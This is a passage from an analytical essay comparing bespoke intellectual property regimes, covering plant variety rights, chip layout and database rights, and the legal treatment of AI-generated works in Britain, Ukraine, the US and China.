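Other choices in the study could make the estimate too low or too high. The researchers assumed that protected varieties have the same share of the market as of the register. They considered this cautious, probably rightly, because many old, unprotected varieties on the register are hardly grown. They also gave the EU right no credit for unprotected varieties that breeders developed from protected ones. But the figure for ornamentals looks too high. The registers used for the totals list farm crops, vegetables and fruit, and an ornamental variety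 needs no official listing before sale. Unprotected ornamentals are therefore likely to be missing, which would explain why nearly 97 per cent of those counted have the EU right.

A critique for the Swiss campaign group Berne Declaration, *UPOV report on the impact of plant variety protection* (Lieberherr, 2014), had already made the main objection to an earlier UPOV study, in a section headed "The missing counterfactual". The critique also questions UPOV's assumption that more varieties are always better, and concludes that the study gave governments no basis for a decision.

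### Wheat, roses and patents

Independent researchers have mostly studied the United States, where Congress introduced protection for different plants at different times. Alston and Venner asked whether the 1970 Act had improved wheat. Breeders obtained 373 certificates under the Act for varieties they had applied to protect between 1971 and 1995. Private varieties rose from 3 per cent of the American wheat area in 1970 to 30 per cent in the 1990s.

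But private companies do not appear to have invested more. The number of private wheat breeders stayed about the same from 1982 to 1994, while the number of private hybrid maize breeders grew. Public spending on wheat breeding, however, more than doubled in real terms between 1970 and 1993. The price premium of seed wheat over ordinary wheat fell, which suggests that breeders were not collecting higher royalties either.

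Alston and Venner then tested yields in two ways. The first used farm yields from 1950 to 1994 for twelve combinations of state and wheat type, and allowed for weather, fertiliser, prices and the spread of short-stemmed varieties where the data permitted. Yields did not rise significantly in any of the twelve as farmers switched to protected varieties, and in Illinois they fell. This test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In North Dakota, for example, the best estimate was that switching entirely to protected varieties would add 1.5 bushels an acre to an average of 24, with a margin of error of about 8 bushels either way.

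Field trials allowed a more precise test, because every variety at a site gets the same soil, weather and treatment. Alston and Venner analyzed more than 20,000 trial results. Protected spring wheats yielded 0.63 bushels an acre less than unprotected ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They found no significant difference for winter wheat either. They concluded that the certificates had served mainly as a marketing tool.

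By contrast, Kolady and Lesser (2007), in *But Are They Meritorious?*, found from trials of soft white winter wheat in Washington State that protection had contributed to genetic improvement. In the published version, *But are they Meritorious?* (2009), they reasoned that private varieties of this kind yield more and exist only because of the Act. If that premise is true, the Act deserves the credit. But EUIPO used the same sort of premise, and private wheat breeding, though small, did not grow after 1970 as one would expect if the Act had made it possible. Their result also covers only one type of wheat in one state, so Alston and Venner's broader evidence should count for more.

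Plant variety rights may have worked better for other crops. Moser and Rhode cite research on cotton that suggests a positive effect, and surveys in which companies said the Act had encouraged them to spend more on research.

Moser and Rhode studied roses under the older plant patent system of 1930. Nearly half of the 3,010 plant patents granted up to 1970 were for roses, but even a large number of patents doesn't show that they caused any innovation. Moser and Rhode therefore matched the patents with the American Rose Society's register of new roses, which gives breeders a name and some prestige but no legal rights.

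Breeders patented only 18 per cent of the roses registered between 1931 and 1970. American breeders created 39 per cent of new roses from 1900 to 1930, but their share then fell to 21 per cent. Several of the most successful "American" roses came from European plants that American nurseries began to propagate when the Second World War cut off imports. Moser and Rhode think large nurseries took out patents mostly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

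The fall to 21 per cent doesn't mean that patents did harm, because the Depression and the war also came after 1930, and the register counts every rose equally, however well known it is. One New Zealand breeder believed that patents had encouraged American firms to start breeding roses on a mass scale. Still, the boom that supporters of the 1930 Act had promised Congress didn't happen.

Stronger rights seem to have had more effect. In 1985 the US patent office decided that ordinary (utility) patents could cover seeds and plants. Unlike the certificates of 1970, these patents let the owner forbid farmers to save seed. Moscona compared crops such as wheat and barley, whose flowers make hybrids difficult, with crops such as maize and cucumbers, where hybrids already gave breeders protection. Both groups had been on similar trends before 1985. Over the next ten years, the number of new varieties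 rose by 119 per cent and yields by 11 per cent in the first group relative to the second. Private research spending increased too.

Farmers paid more for seed but seem to have gained overall. Moscona estimates that the patents raised the total value of American farmland in 2002 by at least 7.5 per cent. The increase in profits came in counties with large farms, so smaller farmers may have gained little.

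He also looked at how share prices reacted when a company received either kind of protection. Patents raised returns by about 0.35 percentage points a day over the next two days, while the older certificates had no detectable effect. But the estimate for certificates is too imprecise to rule out a gain almost as large as the one for patents.

The American certificates gave breeders weak protection. Until 1994 farmers could sell saved seed to their neighbours, and they can still replant it without paying. In the EU, all but small-scale farmers owe a fee for replanting, so the EU right may give breeders more incentive than the American one did, at least where they can collect the fee. Nobody has shown this with a comparison as good as Moscona's. Such a comparison would be hard to make because most member states had national rights before the EU one began, and the new right covered all species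 at once.

### Patents against the freedom to breed

Moscona's results may not be enough reason for Europe to allow patents on varieties, because a patent can take away the breeders' exemption. American patent law requires the owner's permission even for research. If breeders can't build on each other's best plants, the damage may take more than ten years to appear, since a single variety of winter wheat takes 10 to 12 years to develop.

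European law only partly separates patents from plant variety rights. Nobody can patent a plant variety as such, and a patent for a variety that has the EU right has no effect. But a company can patent a trait, such as resistance to a disease, that many varieties may share. The breeders' exemption in the variety right lets a breeder freely cross a protected tomato with another, but it is much less useful if the offspring carry a patented resistance, because the breeder then needs a licence to sell them.

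Gene editing makes such cases more likely, because it produces specific traits that companies can often patent. In June 2026 the European Commission announced on its news page, *Plants section*, the final step in adopting an EU law on plants produced with these new techniques. According to the blog post that Kangxin republished, overlapping rights in the United States can hurt innovation and competition, and companies there go to court over plants more often than in Europe.

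### The evaluation due in late 2026

The Commission is now evaluating the whole system for the first time since 2011. MLex's *Breeders, farmers consulted on EU plant variety IP rights review* (2025) reports that the evaluation began in February 2025, covers saved seed and how variety rights fit with other intellectual property rights, and should finish by late 2026. A public consultation ran from 26 January to 20 April 2026. According to CPVO's *Shaping the Future of Plant Innovation* (2026), the evaluators will apply the Commission's five standard criteria, one of which is whether a single EU-wide right works better than separate national ones.

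This last question is more useful than asking what would happen without any protection, because without the EU right, Europe would probably still have national rights. Answering it would require an estimate of how many varieties breeders would have developed under national rights alone, which neither the 2011 evaluation nor the 2022 study provided.

The industry has already decided what it wants. Euroseeds' *Role of the Community Plant Variety Office (CPVO)* (2026) supports the office and calls its work essential for legal certainty. Garbato's list of changes includes stronger protection while an application is pending and a definition of essentially derived varieties closer to UPOV's guidance. The office's president writes in CPVO's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* that staff have begun to put together proposals for a possible revision of the regulation.

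The evaluation's findings do not appear to have been published yet. Seed World Europe (2026) described it as ongoing in May, and in July the European Commission's *Plants section* still listed the call for input but no findings.

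## What separates the regimes that are used from those that are not?

Owners seem to keep using a bespoke right as long as copying would ruin their investment and nothing else stops the copyist. These conditions hold for roses and wheat but no longer for advanced chips, and they hold for databases only where a stranger takes the contents without agreeing to a contract. There is little good evidence for the more popular explanation that bespoke rights fail because legislators define them too narrowly. Breeders use plant variety law even though it covers a single kind of product, and nobody has shown that the very broad database right led to more databases.

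### Five possible causes

| | Plant varieties | US chip layouts | EU databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up | High | Almost none | Some lawsuits, no register |
| Does the original need persist? | Yes, less so for hybrids | Hardly, for advanced chips | Mainly against strangers |
| How closely does the law follow a technical method? | Loosely: it names a product but tests visible traits | Closely: layers on semiconductor material | Hardly at all |
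| Do other protections serve? | Hybrids and, in the US, patents | Mostly: patents, secret processes | Mostly: contracts, passwords |
| Does a specialist office test and maintain the right? | Yes | No, it only registers | No office |
| Did other countries adopt it? | Yes, by treaty from 1961 | Yes, largely under trade rules from 1995 | Mostly within Europe |

Foreign adoption is the weakest explanation for why some regimes are used and others are not. Members of the World Trade Organization have had to protect chip layouts since the 1990s, yet American registrations kept falling. The database right stayed mostly European, but that can't explain why it had no proven effect inside Europe, where every member state had it. The number of adopting countries is also a poor measure of usefulness, because governments press each other to adopt regimes. Helfer (2007) mentions an American policy of pressing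 developing countries to join the plant variety treaty in *The Demise and Rebirth of Plant Variety Protection*.

Having a specialist office fits the pattern better, since only plant breeders have one that tests what they submit. Breeders of field crops need these tests anyway, so the right costs them little extra. But the low cost can't be the whole explanation, because breeders of ornamentals don't need the tests and still file about half of all European applications.

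Demand for a right may also explain why it is well administered. The European plant variety office is funded by fees, so it can exist only because breeders are willing to pay them. A fee-funded office that examined chip layouts as carefully would have run out of money years ago. The comparison therefore does not show that better administration could have rescued the chip right.

The remaining factors are the persistence of the need and the quality of the alternatives, which together form one cause. A need is unmet only if copying does damage and nothing else prevents it. Both factors changed for chips, because exact copying became harder and companies built up patents. Databases changed less, but contracts and passwords already provided most of the protection. Anyone can graft a rose, and neither the need to protect roses nor the alternatives have changed much since 1961.

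Even this explanation has exceptions. An unmet need doesn't guarantee take-up, as boatbuilders rarely register their designs even though rivals can still copy a hull with a mould. Companies may also register for other reasons. Chinese companies register thousands of chip layouts, partly because registration helps them qualify for a lower tax rate.

"High" take-up is also relative. Janis and Smith (2007), in *Technological Change and the Design of Plant Variety Protection Regimes*, counted about 61,000 plant variety certificates in force across more than sixty countries. Helfer shows how small the plant system is by comparing it with the American patent office, which received 406,000 applications in 2004 alone. Plant breeding is a small industry, so the low count doesn't mean the right is unpopular, but the one success among the three regimes is still modest.

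### Does narrow drafting cause failure?

The case against narrow drafting rests mainly on the chip statute. *Four Reasons and a Paradox* (Ginsburg, 1994) quotes the law professor Kenneth Dam, who wrote that technology had "outpaced the Congress" and that some of the statute's basic definitions were already obsolete. Goldberg contrasted the statute with copyright in software. Congress recognised programs as literary works in 1976, confirmed this in 1980 and added a right to control rentals in 1990. In his view, the courts handled everything else with ordinary copyright principles, while the chip statute had no comparable body of precedent and Congress would have to amend it repeatedly.

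But the makers of ordinary processors and memory chips fit the definition and stopped registering anyway, so the definition's narrowness can't be the main reason the regime fell out of use.

Plant variety law was drafted narrowly and has not failed, so narrow drafting alone does not explain failure. Janis and Smith had predicted that it might fail. They argued that separate regimes become obsolete early because legislators write the technical assumptions of the day into the rules. In 1961, breeders told plants apart by their phenotype, the characteristics people can observe, such as height or flower colour, and the tests for a variety right still depend largely on these. Since the 1970s, however, breeders have increasingly worked with the genotype, a plant's genetic make-up. They can identify a plant from its DNA profile, or pick out promising seedlings by finding a stretch of DNA linked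 to a useful trait.

Janis and Smith thought this undermined the law in two ways. The concept of a "variety" came from farmers and traders who needed names for what they sold, and it fits poorly once breeders treat a plant as a set of genetic data. Faster breeding also lets a competitor use the breeders' exemption to turn a protected plant into a rival product sooner, which puts the original breeder at greater risk. They proposed protecting genetic data through rules against unfair competition instead. Their argument may still be right even though Smith worked for Pioneer Hi-Bred, a seed company whose case against a seed dealer had led the Supreme Court to confirm in 2001 that ordinary patents can cover plants.

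Nearly twenty years later, European breeders still file about 3,000 applications a year, so there has been no general move away from the system. This doesn't completely refute Janis and Smith's warning, which they had limited mostly to the major cereals.

One reason may be that legislators kept amending the law, since a narrow definition does less damage if they regularly update it. The 1991 treaty changed the definition of a variety and extended protection to close derivatives. According to *Bio-legal Subject Matter*, a 2018 farm law widened the American right to cover plants that growers multiply without seed.

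Helfer's less flattering explanation is that companies often keep supporting an outdated rule because they have learned how it works and built their business around it. Breeders' willingness to pay yearly fees doesn't show that they would choose the same system if they could start again.

Janis and Smith treat a regime's separation from patent and copyright law together with its restriction to one industry. Helfer distinguishes the two and suspects that the restriction does more harm, because a single industry has the motive and the means to keep a rule that suits it. The American plant statute of 1970, for example, excluded okra, celery, peppers, tomatoes, carrots and cucumbers, apparently to please the Campbell's Soup Company, and Congress didn't remove the exclusion until 1980. Helfer adds that judges can produce a similar effect under general law by bending its rules to suit particular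 industries.

The database right is a useful test of his idea because it is separate from copyright but serves many industries, from legal publishing to job advertising. It has survived for thirty years without strong evidence of benefit, and by 2018 there was little lobbying for it. An outdated law can apparently survive through inertia, even without the support of a powerful industry.

### A separate regime or general law?

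Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether a new technology needs its own law, but they often mix up two choices. A legislature can write a separate statute or amend a general one, and it can describe a technology in detail or avoid mentioning it. The database right, for example, is a separate law with very general wording. Detailed rules can go out of date even when they are part of a general statute. American copyright law contains detailed rules on how cable companies license television programmes, and Ginsburg notes that many of the economic assumptions behind those rules dated from the mid-1970s and were out of date when the rules took effect in 1978.

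Reichman (2000), in *Of Green Tulips and Legal Kudzu*, makes the most developed case for going beyond patents and copyright. He starts from lead time, the period in which an innovator has the market to itself while competitors catch up. Secrecy used to provide it. But buyers of many modern products, including chips, plants and databases, can learn the know-how from the products themselves, and most improvements to them are too small to patent. The problem is old. In 1787 the British Parliament gave printers of calico and linen two months of protection for new patterns, and countries have swung between too little and too much protection for designs ever since.

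However, Reichman criticises the existing bespoke rights. He compares them to kudzu, a vine that Americans imported to stop soil erosion and that then overran the South. He thinks their main defect is that they let the owner forbid use, which makes it expensive for others to build on small improvements, not that legislators wrote them for particular technologies. He would instead let others build on those improvements in return for payment. Suppose a firm develops a better garden tool and a competitor wants to improve it further. The firm can refuse under an exclusive right, but under a rule like Reichman's the competitor could go ahead and might owe 5 per cent of its sales for three years, or £150,000 if it sells £1 million worth a year.

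All three regimes grant an exclusive right, so exclusivity can't explain why breeders use theirs and chip companies don't, even if he is right about its social cost. The two regimes with registers also reduce the problem he describes by letting breeders cross protected plants and chip designers study protected layouts.

This school made its most specific proposal for software in *A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs* (1994), which Reichman and Pamela Samuelson wrote with the computer scientist Randall Davis and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Davis, Samuelson and colleagues (1996) summarised it for programmers in *A New View of Intellectual Property and Software*. Customers pay for what a program does, but copyright protects its text, and two programs with completely different texts can do the same thing. Most improvements are too small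 for a patent, and secrecy fails because users can see the good ideas on the screen. When Lotus was selling its spreadsheet for about $300, a company called Paperback brought out a detailed clone for about $69.

They proposed to keep copyright for a program's text and add a short ban on cloning its behaviour, with registration and standard licences partly modelled on the chip statute. They said they didn't know how long the ban should last, but guessed two to five years. They also thought the same framework might suit chip designs and databases.

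Ginsburg replied that the proposal came both too soon and too late. It was too soon because the software industry was thriving, nobody had shown that copyright was holding it back, and legislators would be designing a law for a market that might never exist. It was too late because 105 countries had just agreed in trade negotiations to protect programs by copyright. She also doubted that software companies would give up control of their work in return for a licence fee.

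Her side won politically, and the software industry grew enormously without the ban on clones. That growth counts against the manifesto's warning that cheap imitation would discourage investment. It doesn't prove copyright was the better choice, because software companies also obtained patents, and many now run their programs on their own servers, so customers never receive a copy.

Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, made the best-known defence of general law in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. He recalled a dean who was proud that his law school offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve people who buy horses, race them or are kicked by them, but students learn more from the general law of contracts and injuries. Easterbrook thought the same about computer networks. He expected his own knowledge of them to be out of date within five years, so he considered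 tailoring the law to them futile. He advised developing sound intellectual property law first and then applying it to networks.

Chips and databases mostly support his view, since patents and contracts mattered more than the bespoke rights. Even the plant case partly supports him, since ordinary patents seem to have done more for American seed crops than the bespoke certificates did. But patent law fitted plants badly in 1961, and applying the general rules is poor advice for an industry those rules don't cover.

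Easterbrook was less hostile to new rights than his title suggests. He wanted clear property rights in internet domain names, which then went to whoever asked first. He also complained that general copyright law was still unclear about photocopying, years after the Supreme Court had split four to four on it. General rules last longer than specific ones partly because they are vague, but that vagueness leaves people unsure what they may copy.

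### When is a technology a useful category?

Paul Ohm, another law professor, defended technology-specific wording in surveillance law in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He argued that a rule about a named technology stops fitting when the technology changes, which forces the legislature to reconsider it, while a neutral rule applies an old compromise to new facts without that review. On this view, obsolescence could be an advantage, but only if the legislature does reconsider the rule, which Congress didn't do with chips.

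The British scholar Chris Reed has shown that "technology-neutral" can mean different things. A rule may apply in the same way whatever technology people use. It may also cover only one kind of technology but favour no particular way of building it, as when an electronic signature law accepts any secure method of signing. Plant variety law is neutral in this second sense, because it covers only plants but a breeder can qualify with a variety from a traditional cross or from DNA-guided selection. The chip statute is not, since it specifies both the product and the material it is built on. Tying a law to a production method may therefore be riskier than tying it to a product, although two statutes are thin evidence for a general rule.

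Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that technology makes a good target for regulation. She argues that legislators should look at how technological change affects existing law. It may create a harm that no rule covers, leave people unsure whether a rule applies to them, or make a rule too broad, too narrow or pointless. In 1984, copying chips by photograph was a harm that no rule covered, and later changes in manufacturing made much of the remedy pointless. Neither problem depended on whether lawyers regarded semiconductors as a special field.

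Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, reach a similar position. They object that studying one technology at a time hides how often the same questions come back, so lawyers keep reinventing the answers. In their framework, they identify where a technology exposes gaps or overlaps in the law, then compare extending an existing rule, creating a new one and reassessing the whole regime. Their 2025 coursebook, *Technology Law*, still includes a section on the law of the horse, which they call "obligatory".

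On this view, a technology is a useful category when it changes something an existing rule depends on. Self-reproducing plants did that, because a buyer of seed could use it to produce more. Databases did so less clearly, because although copying one became much cheaper, a publisher could still charge for access and cut off a customer who broke the contract.

### How much can three regimes prove?

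Five causes that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and three regimes can cover at most three of them. Several of the causes also occur together. Plant breeders have the persistent need, the weaker alternatives, the specialist office and the early treaty, so comparing plants with the other two regimes cannot show which of the four explains the difference in use.

Comparisons within a single regime, such as ornamentals with field crops or chips before and after the trade agreement, are more informative. They still don't isolate a single cause, because nobody has had the chance to change one while holding the others constant. Ornamentals, for example, also fall outside the exemption for saved seed.

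Success is also not measured the same way for all three rights, because the database right, unlike the other two, has no register. And explaining why people use a right doesn't establish whether it does any good, as the American wheat certificates showed.

The three regimes are also a poor sample. People discuss them because legislators created them and because two have a bad reputation. In *To Promote the Progress*, a plan for a doctoral thesis, Michael (2012) considers a wider set of cases by asking whether states adopted a proposed right, rejected it or absorbed it into existing law. Software belongs in the last group. The United States rejected a right for fashion design, and designers there have had almost no protection from copying since at least 1941, when the Supreme Court ruled against their private scheme to limit it. The worldwide clothing industry still earned more than $1 trillion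 in 2009. European law protects fashion designs, but companies seem to make little use of that protection.

Fashion suggests that cheap copying alone doesn't make a right useful, because dresses are easy to copy and designers apparently recover their costs anyway. A right's usefulness depends on whether copying makes the original investment not worth making, which is much harder to observe than the price of a copy.

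Even sorting the cases involves judgement. Michael counts the American plant patent of 1930 as an extension of patent law and the certificate of 1970 as a new right, though both protect plant breeders. The cases aren't independent either. Reichman traces the chip, plant, boat hull and database rights to the same family of nineteenth-century design laws. If legislators kept copying from one template, the regimes may share weaknesses that comparing them could not reveal.

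## What happened to legal rights written for computer-generated works?

Britain has given copyright to works with no human author since 1988, but hardly anyone seems to have relied on it. The government proposed removing this protection in March 2026, but it is still law. Ukraine created a separate right in such works in 2023, and no one is known to have enforced it. The United States considered a new right and found no need for one. As with chips and databases, legislators expected investors to need protection, but so far investors have gone ahead without it.

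### An author by law

Copyright normally starts with the person who created the work. When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work as its author. This special rule is part of copyright rather than a separate right, but Parliament wrote it for one technology.

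Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts 50 years from the work's creation. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022) contrasts this with the ordinary term of 70 years from the author's death.

The minister responsible, Lord Young, told Parliament that no country had yet passed a copyright law "to deal specifically with the advent of artificial intelligence". He wanted people to invest in AI systems with confidence. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the drafters also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem). Such output was expensive to produce in the 1980s, and it was unclear whether copyright covered it.

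Suppose that in March 2026 a user types "a lighthouse in a storm, as a woodcut" into an image generator and publishes the first result unchanged. The user chose the subject and style but not the shape of the tower or the position of the waves, so the picture probably has no human author. Either the user or the company that runs the generator could count as having made the "necessary arrangements". The UK government thinks the user usually will, and the user would then own the copyright until 2076.

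But copyright covers the picture only if it is original. In 1988 British courts mostly judged originality by skill and labour. Under the influence of EU law, a work must now be its author's own intellectual creation and show a "personal touch". It is hard to see how a picture without an author could meet this test.

*The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold, 2021) examined this conflict. The UK government accepts that there is an apparent contradiction, but doubts that a court would declare section 9(3) meaningless, since Parliament clearly intended it to have some effect. No case has yet shown what an original work without a human author would look like.

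The user could avoid the problem by contributing more, for example by redrawing the tower and rearranging the scene. The result would then be an AI-assisted work with ordinary copyright and the longer term. Section 9(3) therefore matters only for works to which people contribute least.

### A pool game and little else

The best-known case, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, was about a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money. Its designer, David Jones, drew images of the table, balls and cue, and wrote a program that combined them into each picture on the screen. His company, Nova, sued the makers of two other pool games.

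In the 2006 judgment, available from The National Archives, Mr Justice Kitchin found that either Jones or his program had created the pictures. If it was the program, section 9(3) made Jones the author, because he had devised the game's look and the rules for generating each picture, and written the code. The player was not an author, because he contributed no artistic skill and made none of the arrangements, though he could move the cue on the screen by turning a knob.

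The section did not affect the result, because Jones was the author with or without it. Pinsent Masons' *Pool games did not infringe the game that inspired them, says court* (2006) reports that Nova lost anyway, because the features in the rival games were not a substantial part of the original.

The judge's reasoning is hard to apply to the lighthouse picture. The generator's developer wrote the program, as Jones did, but did not design a lighthouse. The user started the program, as the player did, but also decided what the picture would show. The government's view that the user is normally the author is sensible, but it does not bind a court.

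The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Originality and GUIs* (2023) describes section 9(3) as rarely litigated. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, which the UK government says are also largely untested. The shortage of cases over the first three decades is weak evidence that nobody needs the rule now. Copyright arises without registration, so nobody can count its owners, and few people could generate a saleable picture or article by computer before about 2022.

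### From no harm to no benefit

The government first reviewed the rule in a consultation from October 2021 to January 2022. The options were to keep the protection, remove it, or replace it with a narrower or shorter right. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers kept it, saying that they had no evidence of harm and that AI was at an early stage.

In 2022 the government kept the protection because evidence was lacking. In a second consultation, opened in December 2024, it preferred to remove the protection unless respondents produced enough evidence of its benefits. This later test is closer to Husovec's proposal that the database right's benefits should have to exceed its costs.

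The consultation drew 11,520 responses, but fewer than half dealt with computer-generated works. In the online survey, 78 per cent of respondents who addressed these works opposed keeping the protection. This figure mostly reflects who replied, since most respondents came from the creative industries and many used template letters.

The rule was meant to encourage AI companies, so their lack of interest is more informative. Few of them commented in any detail, and OpenAI said removing the rule would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs.

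However, about a third of respondents answered a question about their own organisation, and 41 per cent of those expected removing the protection to have a negative effect. Their most common explanation was that it would cause confusion. Some may have been thinking of AI-assisted works, which would keep their copyright.

In its March 2026 report, the UK government found "minimal evidence" that anyone actively used the protection for computer-generated works or that it affected creativity. It proposed removing the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while continuing to monitor its use. Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026) interprets this as an unfinished policy that may lead to repeal, and later events support this view.

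In October 2026 the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, wrote to a minister to ask which department was in charge of AI and copyright. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), notes that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take. None of its six questions concerns computer-generated works. Section 9(3) remains in force. As with the database right, so few people care about it that it could last for years by default.

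Repeal would end protection for purely AI-generated text and pictures, but a song recording or video made entirely by AI would still have some protection. British law separately protects sound recordings, films and broadcasts whether or not making them involved creativity, so a recording of birdsong has copyright.

### Ukraine's separate right

Ukraine went further than Britain by protecting computer-generated works under a separate right instead of copyright, starting on 1 January 2023. Shtefan (2025), in *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine*, calls this right the first of its kind in the world.

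Article 33 of Ukraine's copyright law covers an object that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation, if it differs from existing similar objects. The right arises automatically and lasts 25 years from the start of the following year. It gives the owner the same economic control as copyright, including over adaptations, but no moral rights, such as the right to be named as author.

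Ownership is the least clear part. The right can belong to the AI program's owner or to a lawful user. In the lighthouse example, either the company or the user might claim the picture, and their contract would have to settle who owns it. A legal guide from Chambers (2026) describes a harder case, in which one company builds a model, a second licenses it, and an employee of the second writes the prompt. The law does not rank their claims. Employers automatically own what their staff write, but that rule does not automatically extend to what a coding assistant generates for them.

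The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024) explains that for the right to be valid, the works used to generate the object, including the program's training data, must also have been used lawfully. An ordinary user has no way of knowing whether they were, so few could prove that they met this condition.

The right is also very broad. When the law was still a draft, Mayidanyk argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right* that only the protection of substantial investment could justify the right. The EU database right requires such an investment, but the final Ukrainian text does not.

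Shtefan points out that nobody owns a bus timetable that a person draws up at little expense, but if an AI system generates the same timetable, someone may own it for 25 years. She also had an image generator produce a Mona Lisa with white hair, and it altered the nose and chin as well. Because the picture differs from the original, it seems to qualify for the same protection.

There is almost no evidence that anyone has used the new right under Article 33. In 2024 the Ukrainian intellectual property office registered a collection of Easter cards, a children's book and a poetry book, all containing AI-generated images. Chambers takes these registrations as proof that Article 33 works in practice. According to the IPKat, they prove much less, because the registration procedure covers copyright, not the new right, and the editor of the Easter cards registered her copyright in the collection.

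Shtefan knew of no case in which anyone had applied the right. Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, likewise report no landmark copyright decisions on AI in Ukraine. In *Copyright and Related Rights*, the office's review of its year, Oleksenko (2025) gives 9,030 copyright registrations but no figure for AI-generated objects. The review lists AI-generated objects among the subjects people asked about most often, so there is some interest in the question.

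Three years is a short time to test the right, and Ukraine has been at war throughout. The government still expects demand. In its intellectual property strategy to 2030, it promises to make registration of the right fully operational, according to dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence, the "Bolar rule" and the end of patent trolling*. A register would make it possible to count the users. But Ukraine also wants to join the EU, which has no such right, and will probably have to amend Article 33 first, according to The IPKat.

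### The American refusal

The U.S. Copyright Office asked the public about AI in 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. About half dealt with whether copyright should cover AI outputs, and the Library of Congress (2025) reports that the vast majority of commenters found existing law adequate.

The U.S. Copyright Office agreed in January 2025, concluding that copyright covers an AI output only where a human determined enough of its expressive elements, and that prompts alone are not enough (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*). A person can still hold copyright in a creative arrangement of AI-generated pictures, or in creative changes to one. The office has registered hundreds of works that contain some AI-generated material.

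The Copyright Office also rejected a bespoke right. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) sets out the office's reasons. AI developers do not appear to need another incentive, because they already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their software, and can profit from being first to market. The office was also concerned about how a flood of AI-generated material would affect human authors.

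Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington reached a compatible result in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register copyright in a picture, naming his AI system as its only author. The court ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author, pointing to provisions that make sense only for people, such as a term based on the author's lifespan. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide how much a person using AI must contribute, since Thaler had listed no human author.

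Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-generated works. In *Li v Liu*, a court protected an AI-generated image because the user had determined some of its details through prompts. The lighthouse picture therefore has a different legal status in each place.

| | Protection for the lighthouse picture | Owner | Protected until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Copyright, if a court accepts that it is original | Usually the user | 2076 |
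| Ukraine | Bespoke right, if the inputs were lawful | The user or the program's owner | End of 2051 |
| EU | Probably none | – | – |
| United States | None | – | – |
| China | Uncertain with so short a prompt | The user, if anyone | Ordinary copyright term |

### The case for a new right

Supporters of a new right have a better case when the output is expensive to make, unlike the lighthouse picture, which cost almost nothing. Suppose a studio spends £50,000 on computing so that AI agents can write, test and illustrate a game over several weeks, while its staff set the goal and make few creative choices. In the United States, a competitor could probably copy most of the finished game lawfully and sell it for less. The studio has the same problem as a chip maker in 1984, because its product is expensive to create but cheap to copy.

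The usual alternatives would not always help the studio. It could keep the code secret on its own servers, but not the pictures and text that players see, and a contract would not bind strangers who copied those. The studio could add human creative work to gain copyright, but if the game is already good, it would be paying for that work only to satisfy the law.

Another argument for a separate right is certainty. Companies that buy or license software and pictures want to know who owns them. That is hard to establish when ownership depends on how much a person contributed and nobody recorded which part of a program came from a coding assistant. Shtefan credits Ukraine's law with drawing a clear line between AI-generated objects and human works.

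A separate right might also encourage honesty. If AI outputs have no protection and human works have a great deal, people have a reason to hide their use of AI and claim the work as their own. A modest right for AI outputs would reduce that temptation, although anyone who lied without being caught would still get the longer term of protection for human works.

Supporters could defend a narrower right than Ukraine's. Shtefan proposes a right that would require registration and last five years, renewable once. She is also sympathetic to letting others freely rework an AI-generated object, so that the owner could stop only direct copying. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested terms of between two and ten years. Requiring registration would leave most casual output free for anyone to use, because few people would bother to register it.

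### The case against

The usual argument for an exclusive right is that copying would otherwise cause a shortage of new works. The UK government doubts that this applies to wholly AI-generated works, because each additional one costs so little to make. In 2016 a team finished a computer-generated portrait in Rembrandt's style after 18 months of work. Shtefan thinks a 25-year right would have suited that project but not systems that generate hundreds of pictures a minute.

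Investment has also grown without protection. Generative AI attracted $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022, according to Stanford University figures that Shtefan cites. The UK government says that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain, although neither has a rule like section 9(3).

These figures count against Lord Young's argument, which was about investment in AI systems. They don't resolve the game studio's problem, because its money went into one particular output. A company can earn billions by selling access to a model even if its customers can't protect what they make with it.

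The burden on the public depends on how the right works. If a million people each generate 100 pictures a year, an automatic 25-year right would cover 2.5 billion pictures by the time the first rights expired. Most of the pictures would have no commercial value, but anyone who wanted to reuse one would need to find its owner or risk infringing the right.

A right against copying would still leave others free to generate a similar lighthouse for themselves. But two people who give the same system similar prompts may get similar pictures, and the second person might struggle to prove they hadn't copied the first. An owner with thousands of pictures could search the web for matches and demand payment, and many people would pay rather than argue.

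Many British respondents opposed protection because AI-generated works compete with human ones. Refusing protection probably helps human creators most where the buyer needs exclusivity. A publisher that wants to stop others from using its cover, for example, would have a reason to hire a person. Elsewhere, refusal may do little for human creators, because AI-generated pictures would still be available, and being free to copy would make them an even cheaper alternative to an illustrator's work.

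Both existing laws have provided less certainty than hoped. The British rule covers original works that have no author, and the Ukrainian rule gives several people a claim to the same picture. Refusing to protect purely AI-generated works avoids the question of who owns them, but courts still have to decide how much human work is enough for copyright.

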